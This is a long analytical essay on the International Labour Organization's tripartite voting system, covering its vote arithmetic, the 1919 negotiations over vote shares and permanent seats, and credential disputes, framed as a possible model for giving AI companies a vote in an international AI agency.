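# The International Labour Organization's three-party voting as a model for giving AI companies a vote in an international agency

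## How the ILO works and how its votes are counted

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency for work and employment. Its 187 member states negotiate treaties there on matters such as child labour, forced labour, safety at work and the conditions of seafarers. The ILO was founded in 1919 under the Treaty of Versailles and became a specialised agency of the United Nations in 1946. Representatives of employers and workers sit and vote alongside governments in its main bodies. The ILO calls this arrangement tripartism.

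People who write about AI governance bring up the ILO because of those votes. In most international agencies only states vote, and a company that wants to influence a treaty has to persuade a government or speak as an observer. An agency for AI would depend heavily on what a small number of companies know and do, so its designers have to decide whether those companies get a vote, a hearing or neither. The ILO has let private parties vote on treaty texts for more than a century. In *Who Decides?*, a study of representation and power inside the ILO, Louis (2019) treats tripartism as specific to the ILO among international organisations. Some others do include non-state bodies in their decisions. Louis names the International Organization for Standardization, which writes technical standards rather than treaties.

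### The Conference, the Governing Body and the Office

The International Labour Conference, the ILO's yearly assembly, meets in Geneva in June. It adopts Conventions, which are treaties open to the member states, and Recommendations, which are non-binding guidelines. Each member state sends four delegates: two for the government, one for the country's employers and one for its workers. This 2:1:1 rule came out of hard bargaining in 1919. If every state sent a full delegation, the Conference would have 748 votes, with 374 held by governments and 187 each by employers and workers.

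Attendance at the Conference is far higher than that. More than 5,700 people attended in June 2026, according to the Irish Congress of Trade Unions' *Report on the International Labour Conference 2026* (2026), and most of them cannot have had a vote. Each delegate may bring two advisers for every technical item on the agenda, which in 2025 came to as many as 14 advisers per delegate and 60 people per country. In the plenary, an adviser may speak only at the delegate's request and with the permission of the Conference's president, and may vote only when standing in for the delegate.

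Between Conferences the Governing Body runs the organisation. It has 56 voting members, 28 from governments and 14 each from employers and workers, the same 2:1:1 ratio as at the Conference. It also has 66 deputy members (28, 19 and 19), according to *Key documents*, a reference page of the International Organisation of Employers (IOE), the worldwide federation of national employers' bodies. Deputies take part but cannot vote. Ten of the 28 government seats belong to the states "of chief industrial importance", which are Brazil, Britain, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States. That list last changed in 1983. The government delegates of the remaining states elect the other eighteen, and the employer and worker delegates at the Conference elect their own members. All elected members serve for three years. Louis found that these elections are mostly a formality,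 because the regional groups of governments, the IOE and its trade union counterpart settle the names beforehand.

The Governing Body meets three times a year. It sets the Conference's agenda, prepares the budget and chooses the Director-General, and delegates told Louis that everything is at stake there. In November 2026 it gave Gilbert Houngbo of Togo a second term by secret ballot, with 51 votes for and 5 abstentions, as 王 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua in *国际劳工组织总干事洪博获连任*. A candidate needs the votes of more than half of the 56 members, or at least 29. Governments have 28 votes, so even if they all agreed, they could not choose the Director-General without the support of at least one employer or worker member.

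The third organ is the International Labour Office, the permanent staff under the Director-General. They may not take instructions from any government or outside body. They write the background reports, draft the treaty texts and advise governments that ask for help, and several of the delegates Louis interviewed called the ILO "quadripartite" for that reason. The trade and development partnership eTrade for all noted that Director-General Houngbo's report to the 2026 Conference was about AI and decent work.

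### Who holds a vote

The *Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1919), which the members have amended several times, sets out the basic rules. Under article 4, every delegate votes individually, so a country's employer and worker delegates are each free to vote against its government. In practice, the employer delegates of all countries form an Employers' Group and the worker delegates form a Workers' Group. Each group chooses its own officers and usually agrees on a common position, so on most contested questions an employer delegate from Brazil votes with one from Japan rather than with the Brazilian government.

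The government formally names all four delegates, but article 3 obliges it to choose the two non-government delegates in agreement with the country's most representative organisations of employers and of workers, "if such organizations exist". The government also pays the travel and living costs of the whole delegation. Because it names and pays for the delegates, a government could send an ally to represent workers or employers. To guard against this, a three-person Credentials Committee, with one member from each group, examines objections, and the Conference can refuse to admit a delegate by two-thirds of the votes cast. Disputes over that power make up a good part of the ILO's history.

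A government might also send only one of the two non-government delegates. If it names an employer delegate but no worker delegate, the employer may sit and speak at the Conference but not vote, and the same applies to a worker delegate sent without an employer. If the Conference rejects one of them for bad credentials, the other loses the vote as well. The rule keeps employer and worker votes equal in number across the Conference, and it gives a country's employers a selfish reason to want a worker delegate there. It does not punish the government, whose two delegates keep their votes and now cast all of the country's votes instead of half.

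A member state loses its vote in the Conference and the Governing Body when its arrears reach two full years of contributions, unless the Conference decides by a two-thirds majority that the arrears were beyond the state's control. The trade union guide *Participation of unions in the International Labour Conference* reproduces the ILO's table of speaking and voting rights, which applies the suspension to all four of the state's delegates. Only states pay into the budget, so an employer delegate can lose a vote over a debt that employers never owed.

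No company has a seat, however large. Under the Constitution, only organisations represent employers, so a firm that wants to influence an ILO text has to work through the employers' federation in its own country or in the countries where it operates. Internationally, this work goes through the International Organisation of Employers, which, according to Louis, arranges who joins the employers' side of the Governing Body. Article 3 does not stop a federation from picking a company manager as delegate or adviser, but that manager then represents all the country's employers. Employers in a large country get no extra votes, so those of the United States and those of Luxembourg each have one vote in the Conference.

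Business therefore votes at the ILO only through employer delegates. A government appoints each delegate, a federation accepts the appointment, and the delegate usually follows a position that a worldwide group of federations has agreed. That position may differ considerably from what a single firm wants, or a handful of firms whose interests are unlike those of other employers.

### From agenda item to final vote

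Convention No. 193, on decent work in the platform economy, is the newest ILO treaty and went through the ordinary procedure. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, and its contents were disputed.

The Governing Body first decides whether to put a subject on the Conference's agenda. For platform work, it asked the Office in March 2021 to convene a meeting of experts from the three groups, which took place in October 2022. Within weeks, the Governing Body put platform work on the agenda of the 2025 Conference, without yet deciding whether the result should be a treaty, and asked the Office to analyse gaps in the existing standards. In March 2023, after receiving that analysis, it chose standard-setting by "double discussion", the usual method, in which the Conference debates a text in two successive years. Employers and workers hold half the votes in the Governing Body.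 Any government, but neither of the other two groups, may formally object to an agenda item, which then stays on the agenda only if two-thirds of the votes cast at the Conference favour keeping it.

The Office then issued two reports before delegates debated any text. The first, sent out on 31 January 2024, covered law and practice around the world and included a questionnaire asking whether there should be a new instrument and what should be in it. The second, with the replies and a set of proposed conclusions, followed on 3 February 2025 (ILO, *International Labour Conference Guide*, 2025).

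The first discussion took place in June 2025, in a committee set up for the purpose. Committees do nearly all the substantive work of the Conference, but nothing they produce has any standing until the plenary adopts it. The three groups register different numbers of members in a committee, and the Conference's rules of procedure weight the votes so that each group has equal strength. Governments therefore have a third of the voting power in committee, where delegates settle the wording, compared with half in the plenary. Employers have a third in committee and a quarter in the plenary.

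The weighting produces some very large vote totals. CICOPA, the international federation of worker cooperatives, reported in *Is this a giant leap in the making?* that the committee chose a binding Convention, supplemented by a Recommendation, by 1,480 votes to 1,064. The total of 2,544 is over three times the number of votes a full plenary could cast. The winning side's 58 per cent was enough in committee, where a simple majority decides, but would have failed in a final vote on a treaty.

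After the first discussion, the Office drafts an instrument, sends it to governments, employers and workers for comment, and revises it. A year later, a committee again discusses the text and amends it. Tim De Meyer, an ILO adviser on standards, explained in UN Today's *How are international labour standards born?* that the aim is a text all sides can accept, even if it fully satisfies none of them. The committee finished its work on the platform Convention on 11 June 2026, and the plenary voted the next day. The result was 406 for, 8 against and 36 abstentions, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026).

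A vote to adopt a Convention or a Recommendation must pass two tests. The first is a two-thirds majority of the votes cast, which would be 499 if all 748 delegates voted. At that attendance, the 374 government delegates would fall 125 short without support from employers or workers. Governments and workers together would have 561 votes, enough to adopt a text over the united opposition of employers. Blocking a text would take 250 votes, so the 187 employer delegates would need another 63, or about one government delegate in six. At full attendance, then, neither employers nor workers could veto a text alone, but each group would have about three-quarters of the votes needed to block one.

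The second test is the quorum, without which a ballot is void. According to the ILO guide, the votes for and against must together equal at least half the number of delegates who are attending and entitled to vote. If 600 such delegates are present, at least 300 must vote yes or no. Abstentions do not count towards the 300, so a group can sometimes do more to defeat a proposal by abstaining than by voting against it. On 12 June 2026, the yes and no votes on the platform Convention totalled 414. The quorum would have been only 374 even if all 748 eligible delegates had attended, so the Convention passed this test as well as the first.

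Most other questions need only a simple majority, and many never come to a vote because the groups settle them by consensus. The Constitution gives governments a larger role in a few decisions. A committee with only government members, one per state, examines the budget before the whole Conference votes on it. When a country outside the United Nations applies to join the ILO, it needs the votes of two-thirds of the delegates attending, including two-thirds of the government delegates present and voting. Private delegates therefore vote on admission but cannot approve it without the governments' support. The final vote on a Convention does not include a separate count of government delegates.

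### What a state owes after the vote

Under article 20, a Convention adopted by the Conference binds only the members that ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound. Governments and parliaments make that decision under their own country's law. Employers and workers help to write the text, but they have no vote at the ILO on ratification. The European Union likewise described ratifying and implementing the platform Convention as the task of governments in its closing statement, *ILC114* (2026).

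Adoption still places some duties on every member state, including those that voted no. Under article 19 of the ILO Constitution, each state must bring a new Convention before the authority that can act on it, normally the parliament, within a year of the end of the Conference session, or within 18 months in exceptional circumstances. For the platform Convention, that means June 2027, or December 2027 at the latest. If the parliament agrees, the state ratifies. If not, the state's only further obligation is to report, when the Governing Body asks, on its law and practice in the area and on what is preventing ratification. A two-thirds majority that includes private votes can therefore oblige a government to put a text before its parliament and explain itself afterwards, but not to do what the text requires.

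A Convention normally enters into force twelve months after two member states have ratified it, and for each later state twelve months after that state ratifies. The ILO's supervisory system, in which employers and workers again have seats, then examines whether states comply. The number of ratifications varies with the treaty and with how hard the ILO pushes for it. By January 2019, the eight Conventions that the ILO then classed as fundamental had received 92 per cent of all possible ratifications, according to its *Rules of the game* (2019). A new and disputed Convention may fall far short of that. The employment law firms of Ius Laboris told their clients that national governments must now decide whether to ratify the platform Convention.

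I think the ban on reservations is the best reason to believe that the private vote matters, even though governments keep the last word.

Many other treaties let a state join while declaring that it will not follow a certain article. The ILO does not accept this, because it regards a Convention as a package that three parties agreed together. Many Conventions do contain flexibility clauses, which let a state exclude some categories of workers or start with a lower standard, but employers and workers voted on those clauses as part of the text. A phrase that the Employers' Group wins in committee therefore becomes part of the text that every ratifying country accepts.

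Private delegates also vote on existing obligations in one case, when the Conference decides whether to abrogate a Convention that has lost its purpose. The Conference has had this power since an amendment to the Constitution came into force, and can use it only to release states from a treaty, not to add to their obligations. Abrogation requires a proposal from the Governing Body and two-thirds of the votes cast. The Conference agreed to abrogate two Conventions in June 2017 and six more a year later.

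If a Convention fails to get the two-thirds majority it needs, article 21 allows any member states that still want it to agree to it among themselves and register it with the United Nations. A blocking minority can therefore only prevent the text from becoming an ILO Convention, which every member would have to put before its parliament.

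## How the vote shares were bargained in 1919

The 2:1:1 rule comes from a commission that the Paris Peace Conference appointed at the end of January 1919 to draft the labour part of the peace treaties. The Commission on International Labour Legislation met 35 times between 1 February and 24 March. Its fifteen members came from nine countries, with two each from the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Belgium, and one each from Cuba, Poland and Czechoslovakia. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, chaired the commission.

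Many of the members already knew one another. Van Daele (2005, *Engineering Social Peace*) traces them to pre-war networks, above all the International Association for Labour Legislation, a private society of academics and officials. Its work had led to two treaties in 1906, one against white phosphorus in match factories and one against night work for women. Under that pre-war system, experts made proposals and only governments decided.

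Employers had almost no part in the negotiation that gave them a quarter of the ILO's votes. Their one representative, Hurley of the American Shipping Board, left after the first sitting. Hansard's *Commission of National Labour Legislation* records that when an MP asked in February whether employers should have a place on the Commission, Bonar Law replied for the government that it had taken steps to collect the views of both sides. Employers' protests led them to organise internationally in March 1920.

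The British delegation brought a detailed draft, which the Commission chose at its second sitting as the basis for discussion. Tosstorff's *The International Trade-Union Movement and the Founding of the International Labour Organization* treats this choice as decisive because it meant members would argue mainly about how the organisation would work and leave the content of labour protection until the end. That suited the British government, which had proposed a permanent organisation partly to keep the peace treaty from becoming a code of social policy. Representatives of the Labour Party and the Trades Union Congress had joined the British preparations and helped develop the idea of seating employers and workers beside governments.

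### One government vote or two

The British draft gave each country three representatives, with two votes for the government's and one each for the employers' and workers'. The labour movement's most prominent figures in the room disagreed over the government's share. Gompers wanted one vote for each of the three representatives. Emile Vandervelde, the Belgian minister of justice and president of the Second International, the federation of socialist parties, wanted two government delegates with one vote each.

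The Commission summarised both cases in its report, which is annexed to the US State Department's *Preliminary Peace Conference, Protocol No. 4, Plenary Session of April 11, 1919* (1919). The French, American, Italian and Cuban delegations favoured equal votes. They argued that workers would distrust the new organisation from the start and would never accept being outvoted three to one by governments and employers together. They also argued that two government votes would give states a veto. Gompers also wanted as little government involvement in the ILO as possible, because his federation preferred contracts between unions and employers to labour laws of any kind.

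The British and Belgian delegations replied that the Conference would not only pass resolutions but also draft treaties that governments would have to put before their legislatures. They argued that if governments held only a third of the votes, the Conference could adopt Conventions that most of them opposed. Legislatures would then reject the texts, and the Conference would soon lose its influence. At the sitting of 6 February, Vandervelde added the more theoretical argument that government delegates would speak for consumers and the employer and worker delegates for producers, so the two interests would balance.

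He made his better argument, which was arithmetical, to the Peace Conference in April. A Convention needed two-thirds of the votes. With equal shares, the employers would hold a third, so a single government voting with them could defeat any text. With two votes per government, workers could pass a Convention without the support of every government. Forty states sent delegates to the first International Labour Conference, in Washington in October 1919. If all forty had sent full delegations and every delegate had voted, the two schemes would have compared as follows.

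| | One vote each | Two votes for the government |
|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 120 | 160 |
| Votes needed to adopt a Convention | 80 | 107 |
| Workers and all governments together | 80 | 120 |
| Government votes the workers could afford to lose | 0 | 13 |
| Employers and workers without any government | 80 (enough) | 80 (27 short) |
| All governments voting against | 40 (cannot block) | 80 (can block) |

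Both camps were right about the arithmetic. Two government votes gave governments a veto if they acted together, and also made it much harder for employers to block a text. But they made it just as much harder for workers to block one. Under the rule Vandervelde wanted, governments and employers could more easily adopt a Convention over the united opposition of workers, which was what Gompers feared. Gompers reduced that danger by obtaining a clause under which no state could be asked to lower its existing protection of workers because of a Convention.

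The outcome then depended on how governments would vote. Vandervelde believed that unions had become strong enough to pull the state to their side, at least where democracy was well established. In 1921 Gompers accused him of having gambled on socialist governments coming to power everywhere. Historians have sided with Gompers about how governments would vote. Van Daele calls Vandervelde's expectation a grave miscalculation, and Tosstorff writes that governments and employers usually stood together on controversial questions important to workers. Equal votes would not necessarily have served workers better. If governments tend to side with employers, workers lose under either rule, and under equal votes they would have lost as soon as one government voted against them.

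The members considered several compromises before voting. On 7 February Vandervelde and George Barnes, the lead British negotiator and a trade unionist in the war cabinet, proposed equal votes for ordinary business and a double government vote only for the Conference's final decision on a Convention. Three days later Louis Loucheur of France proposed two representatives for each of the three groups, so that farming could be represented separately. Ernest Mahaim, a Belgian law professor, objected that so many voting members would be unworkable and suggested technical advisers instead, which is how the ILO came to have them. Vandervelde consulted his own advisers, who included workers and employers, and returned to his first proposal.

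The proposal to give each government two delegates passed by eight votes to six. The Polish and Czechoslovak members, undecided until the last moment, settled the result. If both had voted the other way, equal votes would have won eight to six. The United States, France and Italy voted against, which accounts for all six noes if both members of each delegation took part. The Cuban member, whom the Commission's report places on the same side, probably abstained or was away. *The Labour Commission* (1919), a Paris cable of 20 February printed in New Zealand's Manawatu Standard, reported the outcome in a few lines. Léon Jouhaux, the head of the French union federation, the CGT, read out a protest that the decision offended French traditions of equality. The Italians took some consolation from thinking that a government with two delegates could use one to represent agriculture.

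### What a vote could bind

The Commission had a harder time agreeing on what a two-thirds vote would oblige states to do. Under the British draft, every state would have had to ratify a Convention unless its legislature disapproved within a year. France and Italy wanted states to have to ratify even if their legislatures objected. Under their proposal, a state could appeal once to the Executive Council of the League of Nations, which could ask the Conference to reconsider. If the Conference reaffirmed its decision, the state could not appeal again.

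The American delegation could accept neither plan. The forty-eight states controlled most labour law in the United States, and the federal government could not promise legislation it had no power to pass. The talks nearly collapsed at the third reading in March. A small group of American, British and Belgian members then worked out a solution, with advice from James Shotwell, a Columbia University historian in the American peace delegation. Under their solution, the Conference could adopt Recommendations as well as Conventions. Member states would have to submit either kind of text to their legislatures, as they still do, but would have no further duty if the legislature refused it. A federal state with limited treaty powers could treat a Convention as a Recommendation.

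Barnes admitted to the Peace Conference that federal states had received lighter duties than the others, and called this bad but unavoidable. The Italian delegation abstained on the article because it thought the Conference's powers were too weak, and the Japanese delegation abstained because it had no instructions.

France and Italy had asked for both equal votes and compulsory ratification. Together, these rules would have let employers and workers impose a labour law on every member state without a single government's vote, because their 80 of the 120 votes would have met the two-thirds requirement. The only check would have been the appeal to the League. Most of the Commission thought that compulsory ratification alone would drive a considerable number of states to stay out, or to join and then leave. States therefore accepted votes for employers and workers in a body whose decisions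 they could decline, but there was no majority at Paris for giving them votes on texts that bound states directly.

### Why governments gave votes away

Governments had urgent reasons to offer labour something in early 1919. Communists had taken power in Russia, and attempts to set up soviet republics in Hungary and Bavaria hurried the Commission along, according to 1914-1918-online's encyclopedia article *International Labour Organization* (2020). David Morse, who directed the ILO from 1948 to 1970, recalled in *Before Versailles* that people generally recognised the need to act quickly on worker unrest, particularly in Europe. Vandervelde openly used the fear of revolution when he told the Peace Conference that there were two ways to make the revolution then under way, the Russian and the British, and that the Commission had chosen the British one. Lloyd George had sent an army aeroplane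 to fetch him from Brussels for the speech because the organisers still expected heavy opposition.

The war had also left states indebted to the unions. In July 1916 union leaders from Britain, France, Italy and Belgium met in Leeds and agreed on a programme of labour protection for the eventual peace treaty. The French paper behind the programme argued that workers' sacrifices entitled them to help shape the post-war order. The House of Commons heard the same argument on 3 July 1919, when members were told that workers had made up at least three-quarters of the victorious armies and had won "a right to a corner of their own" in the treaty (Hansard 1919).

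A third motive was commercial. A country that shortened its working day might lose trade to one that did not, and Barnes told the Peace Conference that this fear, or the excuse of it, had often stopped reforms. The July speech in the Commons included a complaint about goods from low-paid countries. An international standard would protect high-wage countries as well as their workers, so it had some appeal to governments that cared little for unions. Poorer countries saw this as a threat. Lord Sinha said the Indian delegation had watched the drafting with misgiving, because outside pressure might force unsuitable rules on India. India accepted the plan after Britain added a clause requiring the Labour Conference to take account of climate, undeveloped industry and other special circumstances.

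These motives explain why governments wanted a labour organisation, but not why employers and workers should vote in it, when governments could have let them speak and kept the decision for themselves. The Commission argued in its report that the Conference would have to represent everyone concerned with industry and win their trust, so employers' and workers' delegates must be free to speak and vote independently of their governments. Barnes described individual voting as new and expected it to encourage an international spirit.

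He also said that he had once put more faith in penalties, but had come to think that they should stay well in the background and that the ILO should work through publicity and goodwill. A body that works this way depends on the people who will have to live with its standards, and gains a good deal from having them vote for the text. Governments gave up little power by sharing the vote. They held half of the votes themselves, they could block any Convention if they voted together, and a state that was outvoted only had to put the text before its own legislature. The Peace Conference approved the plan unanimously on 11 April.

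### What the unions had asked for

By then the unions wanted much more, although their demands had been modest during the war. The Leeds programme of 1916 provided for an international commission to prepare proposals for governments to decide on. In February 1919, while the Commission was sitting in Paris, union delegates from both sides of the war met in Berne. They demanded half of the votes at future labour conferences, and they wanted the conferences' decisions to bind states. Wilhelm Jansson, the German unionist who presented the plan, included no separate seats for employers, apparently because he thought governments already represented them.

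The unions got a quarter of the votes, equal to the employers' share, in a Conference that could not bind anyone. Jouhaux tried and failed to get the Berne programme written into the treaty. The Commission instead added nine general principles, such as a weekly day of rest and freedom of association, which the governments redrafted repeatedly before agreeing. In May the German government, which was not a party to the negotiations, took up the unions' demand for half the votes and binding decisions. The Allies saw this as an attempt to divide them and refused.

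At the end of July the International Federation of Trade Unions met in Amsterdam to refound itself. Jouhaux and a Dutch colleague compared the Berne demands with the ILO's charter point by point and concluded that the charter had left them out or weakened them. The congress adopted their resolution by a wide majority. Gompers proposed a milder one, in which he conceded that the charter fell short but called for putting it into effect at once. Only the British delegation supported him.

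Even so, the congress agreed to go to Washington, on condition that all countries could take part, including the defeated ones, and that only the federation's member unions would represent workers. The Washington Conference admitted Germany and Austria. Tosstorff found that the federation adapted to the ILO very quickly and soon organised much of its international work around it. The federation evidently thought a quarter of the votes was worth having, even in a body with weak powers that it had just denounced. Gompers had approved the Commission's text only after a sleepless night and had promised to campaign for it at home, but the US Senate rejected the peace treaty and the United States stayed out of the ILO until 1934.

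### Seats for states "of chief industrial importance"

The big industrial countries got extra weight in the Governing Body but no extra votes at the Conference. Governments held twelve of the Governing Body's 24 original seats, and eight of those twelve went without election to the members "of the chief industrial importance". The treaty did not define industrial importance and left any dispute over it to the Council of the League of Nations, where employers and workers had no vote.

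The first Governing Body drew complaints at once. According to the Taranaki Herald's *International Labour* (1919), William Gemmill, the South African employers' delegate, protested in Washington that twenty of its members were European, two American and two from elsewhere. India, which had no seat as an industrial power, took its case to the League Council.

A clause in the Commission's draft allowed a state, together with its dominions and colonies, only one government member of the Governing Body, so India and Canada could not have held seats alongside Britain. On 11 April Sir Robert Borden of Canada persuaded the Peace Conference to let its drafting committee align the ILO's membership rules with those of the League, in which India and Canada were members in their own right. His motion probably opened the way for the clause's removal from the final text, which is reprinted in the International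 Labour Office's *The Labour Provisions of the Peace Treaties* (1920).

To settle India's claim, the League had to measure industrial importance. The notes to the US State Department's *Chapter I.—Organisation*, an annotated edition of the treaty, list the seven characteristics behind the index of 1922:

- industrial population, including mining and transport
- industrial population as a share of total population
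- length of railway track
- railway track in relation to area
- horsepower used in industry
- horsepower in relation to total population
- size of the merchant fleet

Four of these measure the size of a country's industry and transport. The other three are ratios that measure how industrialised the country is for its population or area, and they can favour small states. Suppose, for example, that each characteristic is scored out of 100 and all seven count equally. A vast, mainly agricultural country that scores 80 on each measure of size and 10 on each ratio averages 50. A small, heavily industrial country that scores 8 and 90 averages 43, so the two are close rivals for a seat. Leaving out the ratios would put the large country ahead by 80 to 8, and counting only the ratios would put the small one ahead by 90 to 10, yet each choice can be defended.

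On 30 September 1922 the Council named Belgium, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy and Japan, adding India as a result of its appeal. The list included both small, densely industrial Belgium and huge, largely rural India. Members of the British Empire now held three of the eight seats.

The index ranked the states, and the top eight received permanent seats. The ninth had to stand for election, even if its score was almost the same as the eighth's. A higher score did not bring a larger vote. Small changes in the formula could therefore matter a great deal to countries near the cutoff, but hardly at all to Britain or Germany.

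From 1934–35 the ILO used a new formula with four criteria: a state's contribution to the League, which was based on an index of national wealth; its industrial importance, judged by industrial population, horsepower and production; the value of its foreign trade; and the number of people in work. The new formula no longer used ratios or counted railways and merchant fleets, so small states with dense industry and countries with large shipping industries lost an advantage. In 1940 the Governing Body decided not to bring the merchant fleet criterion back.

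Political events changed the list at least as much as the formula did. The United States took a seat as soon as it joined in 1934. The Soviet Union, which joined the same year, also held one, and Belgium and Canada must have dropped out to make room, since both later returned as replacements. Canada replaced Germany and China replaced Japan in 1935, Belgium replaced Italy in 1939, and the Netherlands replaced the Soviet Union in 1944. All four replaced states had left the League or the ILO, or were about to. Ranking states by industrial weight could identify the next in line but had no power to keep a large industrial state in the organisation.

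The other members gained a larger share of the votes mainly because the Governing Body grew. In November 1922 the Conference adopted an amendment to enlarge it to 32 members, half of them from governments, and to reserve six of the sixteen government places for non-European states. Employers and workers each had to include two members from outside Europe. The amendment did not take effect until June 1934. It left the number of permanent seats at eight, which reduced their share of all votes from a third to a quarter. Today ten of the 56 seats are permanent, or 18 per cent.

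In 1986 the Conference adopted an amendment that would abolish the permanent seats. The Governing Body would double to 112 members, with 56 from governments and 28 each from employers and workers. Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe would share the government seats according to their number of states, population and economic activity. Economic weight would still count, but for regions instead of single countries.

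The amendment was not in force in November 2026, when the Governing Body still had 56 voting members. Article 36 of the ILO Constitution requires ratification by two-thirds of the member states, or 125 of the present 187, including at least five of the ten that hold permanent seats. Any six of the ten can therefore keep their seats indefinitely by not ratifying. By the early 2020s only Italy and India among the ten had ratified, and India had thereby agreed to give up the kind of seat it won in 1922.

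## Disputes over who may fill a seat: the Dutch unions, Soviet employers and the American withdrawal

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles set how many votes employers and workers would have in the ILO but left open who would cast them. Its article 389, now article 3 of the ILO Constitution, required governments to choose the non-government delegates in agreement with the "most representative" organisations. Within two years, a union federation and its government were in dispute over that phrase. Their dispute led to the first advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the League of Nations' new court in The Hague.

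### The Dutch workers' delegate

Dutch unions had split along religious and political lines. In 1919 the minister of labour invited the five federations he thought most important to agree on a delegate for the Washington Conference. The smallest declined to take part, and three others agreed on a candidate. The largest, the Netherlands Confederation of Trades Unions, thought it was entitled to propose the delegate itself. It supplied the worker delegate to the first two Conferences, but for the third, in 1921, the minister appointed the candidate of the three smaller federations over the Confederation's opposition.

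This account comes from the Court registry's summary of the case, reprinted in the United Nations' *Summaries of Judgments, Advisory Opinions and Orders* (2012). The index to the case file, published by the International Court of Justice, lists a July 1921 letter from the minister to four confederations: the Netherlands, the Catholic, the Christian and the Neutral. The last three were almost certainly the ones that had agreed on a candidate. The minister therefore passed over only one confederation that wanted the seat, the Netherlands Confederation, which was the largest.

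The quarrel extended beyond the Netherlands because the Confederation belonged to the International Federation of Trade Unions, which wanted the workers' seats only for its own member unions. The Christian unions had a rival international federation. If the Dutch appointment stood, any government with divided unions might give the workers' vote to the Christian side.

The Confederation protested to the International Labour Office. During the Conference, the Credentials Committee asked two lawyers for opinions. Albert Thomas, the ILO's first Director, also wrote to the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, who replied the next day. The Conference admitted the delegate but had the Governing Body ask the League's Council to refer the matter to the Court, where Anzilotti sat as a judge in the case seven months after his reply.

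Eleven judges heard the case in June 1922. The British and Dutch governments and the International Labour Office addressed them, as did both union internationals, although neither was a state. The Court gave its opinion on 31 July. It is the first in *Series B*, the International Court of Justice's collection of its predecessor's early advisory opinions.

The judges were willing to assume that the largest federation was also the most representative, though they did not think its size necessarily made it so. They based their decision on the treaty's use of the plural. The treaty requires agreement with the most representative *organisations*, so being the largest did not give a federation a right to the seat. The judges found no general criterion for "representative", and each government had to decide which organisations qualified in the circumstances of its own country.

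The Court then asked whether the Dutch government could do without the Confederation's consent. It held that governments should aim for agreement among all the main federations, but would achieve it so seldom that the treaty could not have made it a condition. A government had to do its best to reach the agreement that would, in the circumstances, best ensure that the country's workers were represented. The Dutch minister had tried for a general agreement and failed, then settled with three federations that together included a majority of the organised workers. The Court held that this was enough.

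The test can leave a government free to choose the majority it finds easier to work with. Suppose that four federations have 40, 25, 20 and 15 per cent of a country's union members. A government that has tried to bring in all four may appoint the candidate of the three smaller ones, which together have 60 per cent. It could equally well defend an appointment agreed with the two largest, which together have 65 per cent. It would struggle to justify a deal with the smallest federation alone. If the largest had 55 per cent of the members, the other three could no longer outnumber it.

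According to the United Nations summary, Thomas drew the stricter lessons from the opinion in his report to the next Conference. Governments had to consult all the most representative organisations and try to bring them to an agreement, and they owed this legal duty to each other. Thomas also pointed out that the Court had not meant to encroach on the powers of the Credentials Committee. A government could therefore satisfy the Court's test and still have to defend its choice before the Conference every year.

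The Dutch dispute was between unions that were all free to recruit members, and the government had honestly consulted them. Japan's dispute was less simple, and its unions were still small. In 1923 Léon Jouhaux, the French union leader, complained that the appointment of Japan's worker delegate replaced the will of organised workers with that of unorganised ones, and said this would not encourage unions to grow. Workers with no union remain a problem for the ILO's rules.

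### Fascist Italy's worker delegate

The dispute over Italy's delegate was about whether his organisation was a union at all. Mussolini's government sent Edmondo Rossoni, the head of the fascist union confederation, to the 1923 Conference as the workers' delegate. The Workers' Group objected, but the Conference admitted him and kept admitting fascist delegates in later years despite repeated objections.

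In its defence, Italy pointed out that the fascist confederation had more members than any other, which by the usual measure made it the most representative. The Workers' Group replied that the fascist corporations enrolled employers as well as workers, and that Italians joined them under pressure from a government that was destroying the alternatives. A 1926 law then gave legal recognition to only one union in each trade, in practice the fascist one, so union membership was no longer evidence of what Italian workers wanted.

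I think the Workers' Group had the better argument, but the voting rules made it hard to win. The Conference can refuse to admit a delegate only by two-thirds of the votes cast. At full attendance, employers and workers together have half the votes, so even if they all vote to exclude someone, they also need a third of the government votes. Governments had little wish to judge one another's labour laws. Employers also had a reason to hesitate, because if the Conference had rejected the Italian worker, the Italian employer would have lost his vote too.

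The workers did control who joined them in committee, and they left the Italian delegates off their lists. A fascist delegate could therefore speak and vote in the plenary but had no part in drafting the texts. This informal penalty needed no two-thirds majority, and the Employers' Group later used it against Soviet managers.

Nazi Germany tried something similar and gave up within days. The regime had destroyed the free unions in May 1933 and replaced them with the German Labour Front. A few weeks later it sent the Front's leader, Robert Ley, to Geneva as the workers' delegate, hoping to win international recognition for the Front. The workers' delegates protested. Ley then caused a diplomatic incident, and the German delegation could not get Wilhelm Leuschner, a leader of the former free unions, to speak up for the regime. In October Germany announced that it was leaving the League and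 the ILO. Ley's conduct and Leuschner's silence explain much of the German failure, though it is often described as a success for the Workers' Group, whereas the Italians, who behaved more tactfully, kept their seat.

### Soviet managers in employers' seats

The Soviet Union first joined the ILO in 1934. It had unions, though not free ones, and no private employers of any size. The Workers' Group welcomed it anyway. *Soviet Employers in the ILO* quotes a 1935 statement by the group's member on the Credentials Committee, who called Soviet entry another step "in the direction of universality", which he considered an important condition for achieving the ILO's aims. The same group had been objecting to Italian delegates from state-controlled unions for over a decade. Many of its members evidently distinguished the Italian regime, which had crushed a socialist labour movement, from the Soviet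 one, which claimed to have put workers in power.

Soviet membership lapsed after the League expelled the country in 1939. When the Soviet Union rejoined in April 1954, western unions were much less friendly. The International Confederation of Free Trade Unions, which non-communist unions had founded in 1949, denied that the communist states were workers' regimes. According to a history of the confederation published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, it also denied that their unions were genuine or represented workers independently of the government.

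The main dispute, however, was over the employers' seat. Ukraine and Byelorussia joined in 1954 as members separate from the Soviet Union, so Moscow could count on three full delegations, or twelve votes. The three "employers" in these delegations were officials who managed state enterprises. The Employers' Group argued unsuccessfully that such officials could not be employers in the sense of the Constitution.

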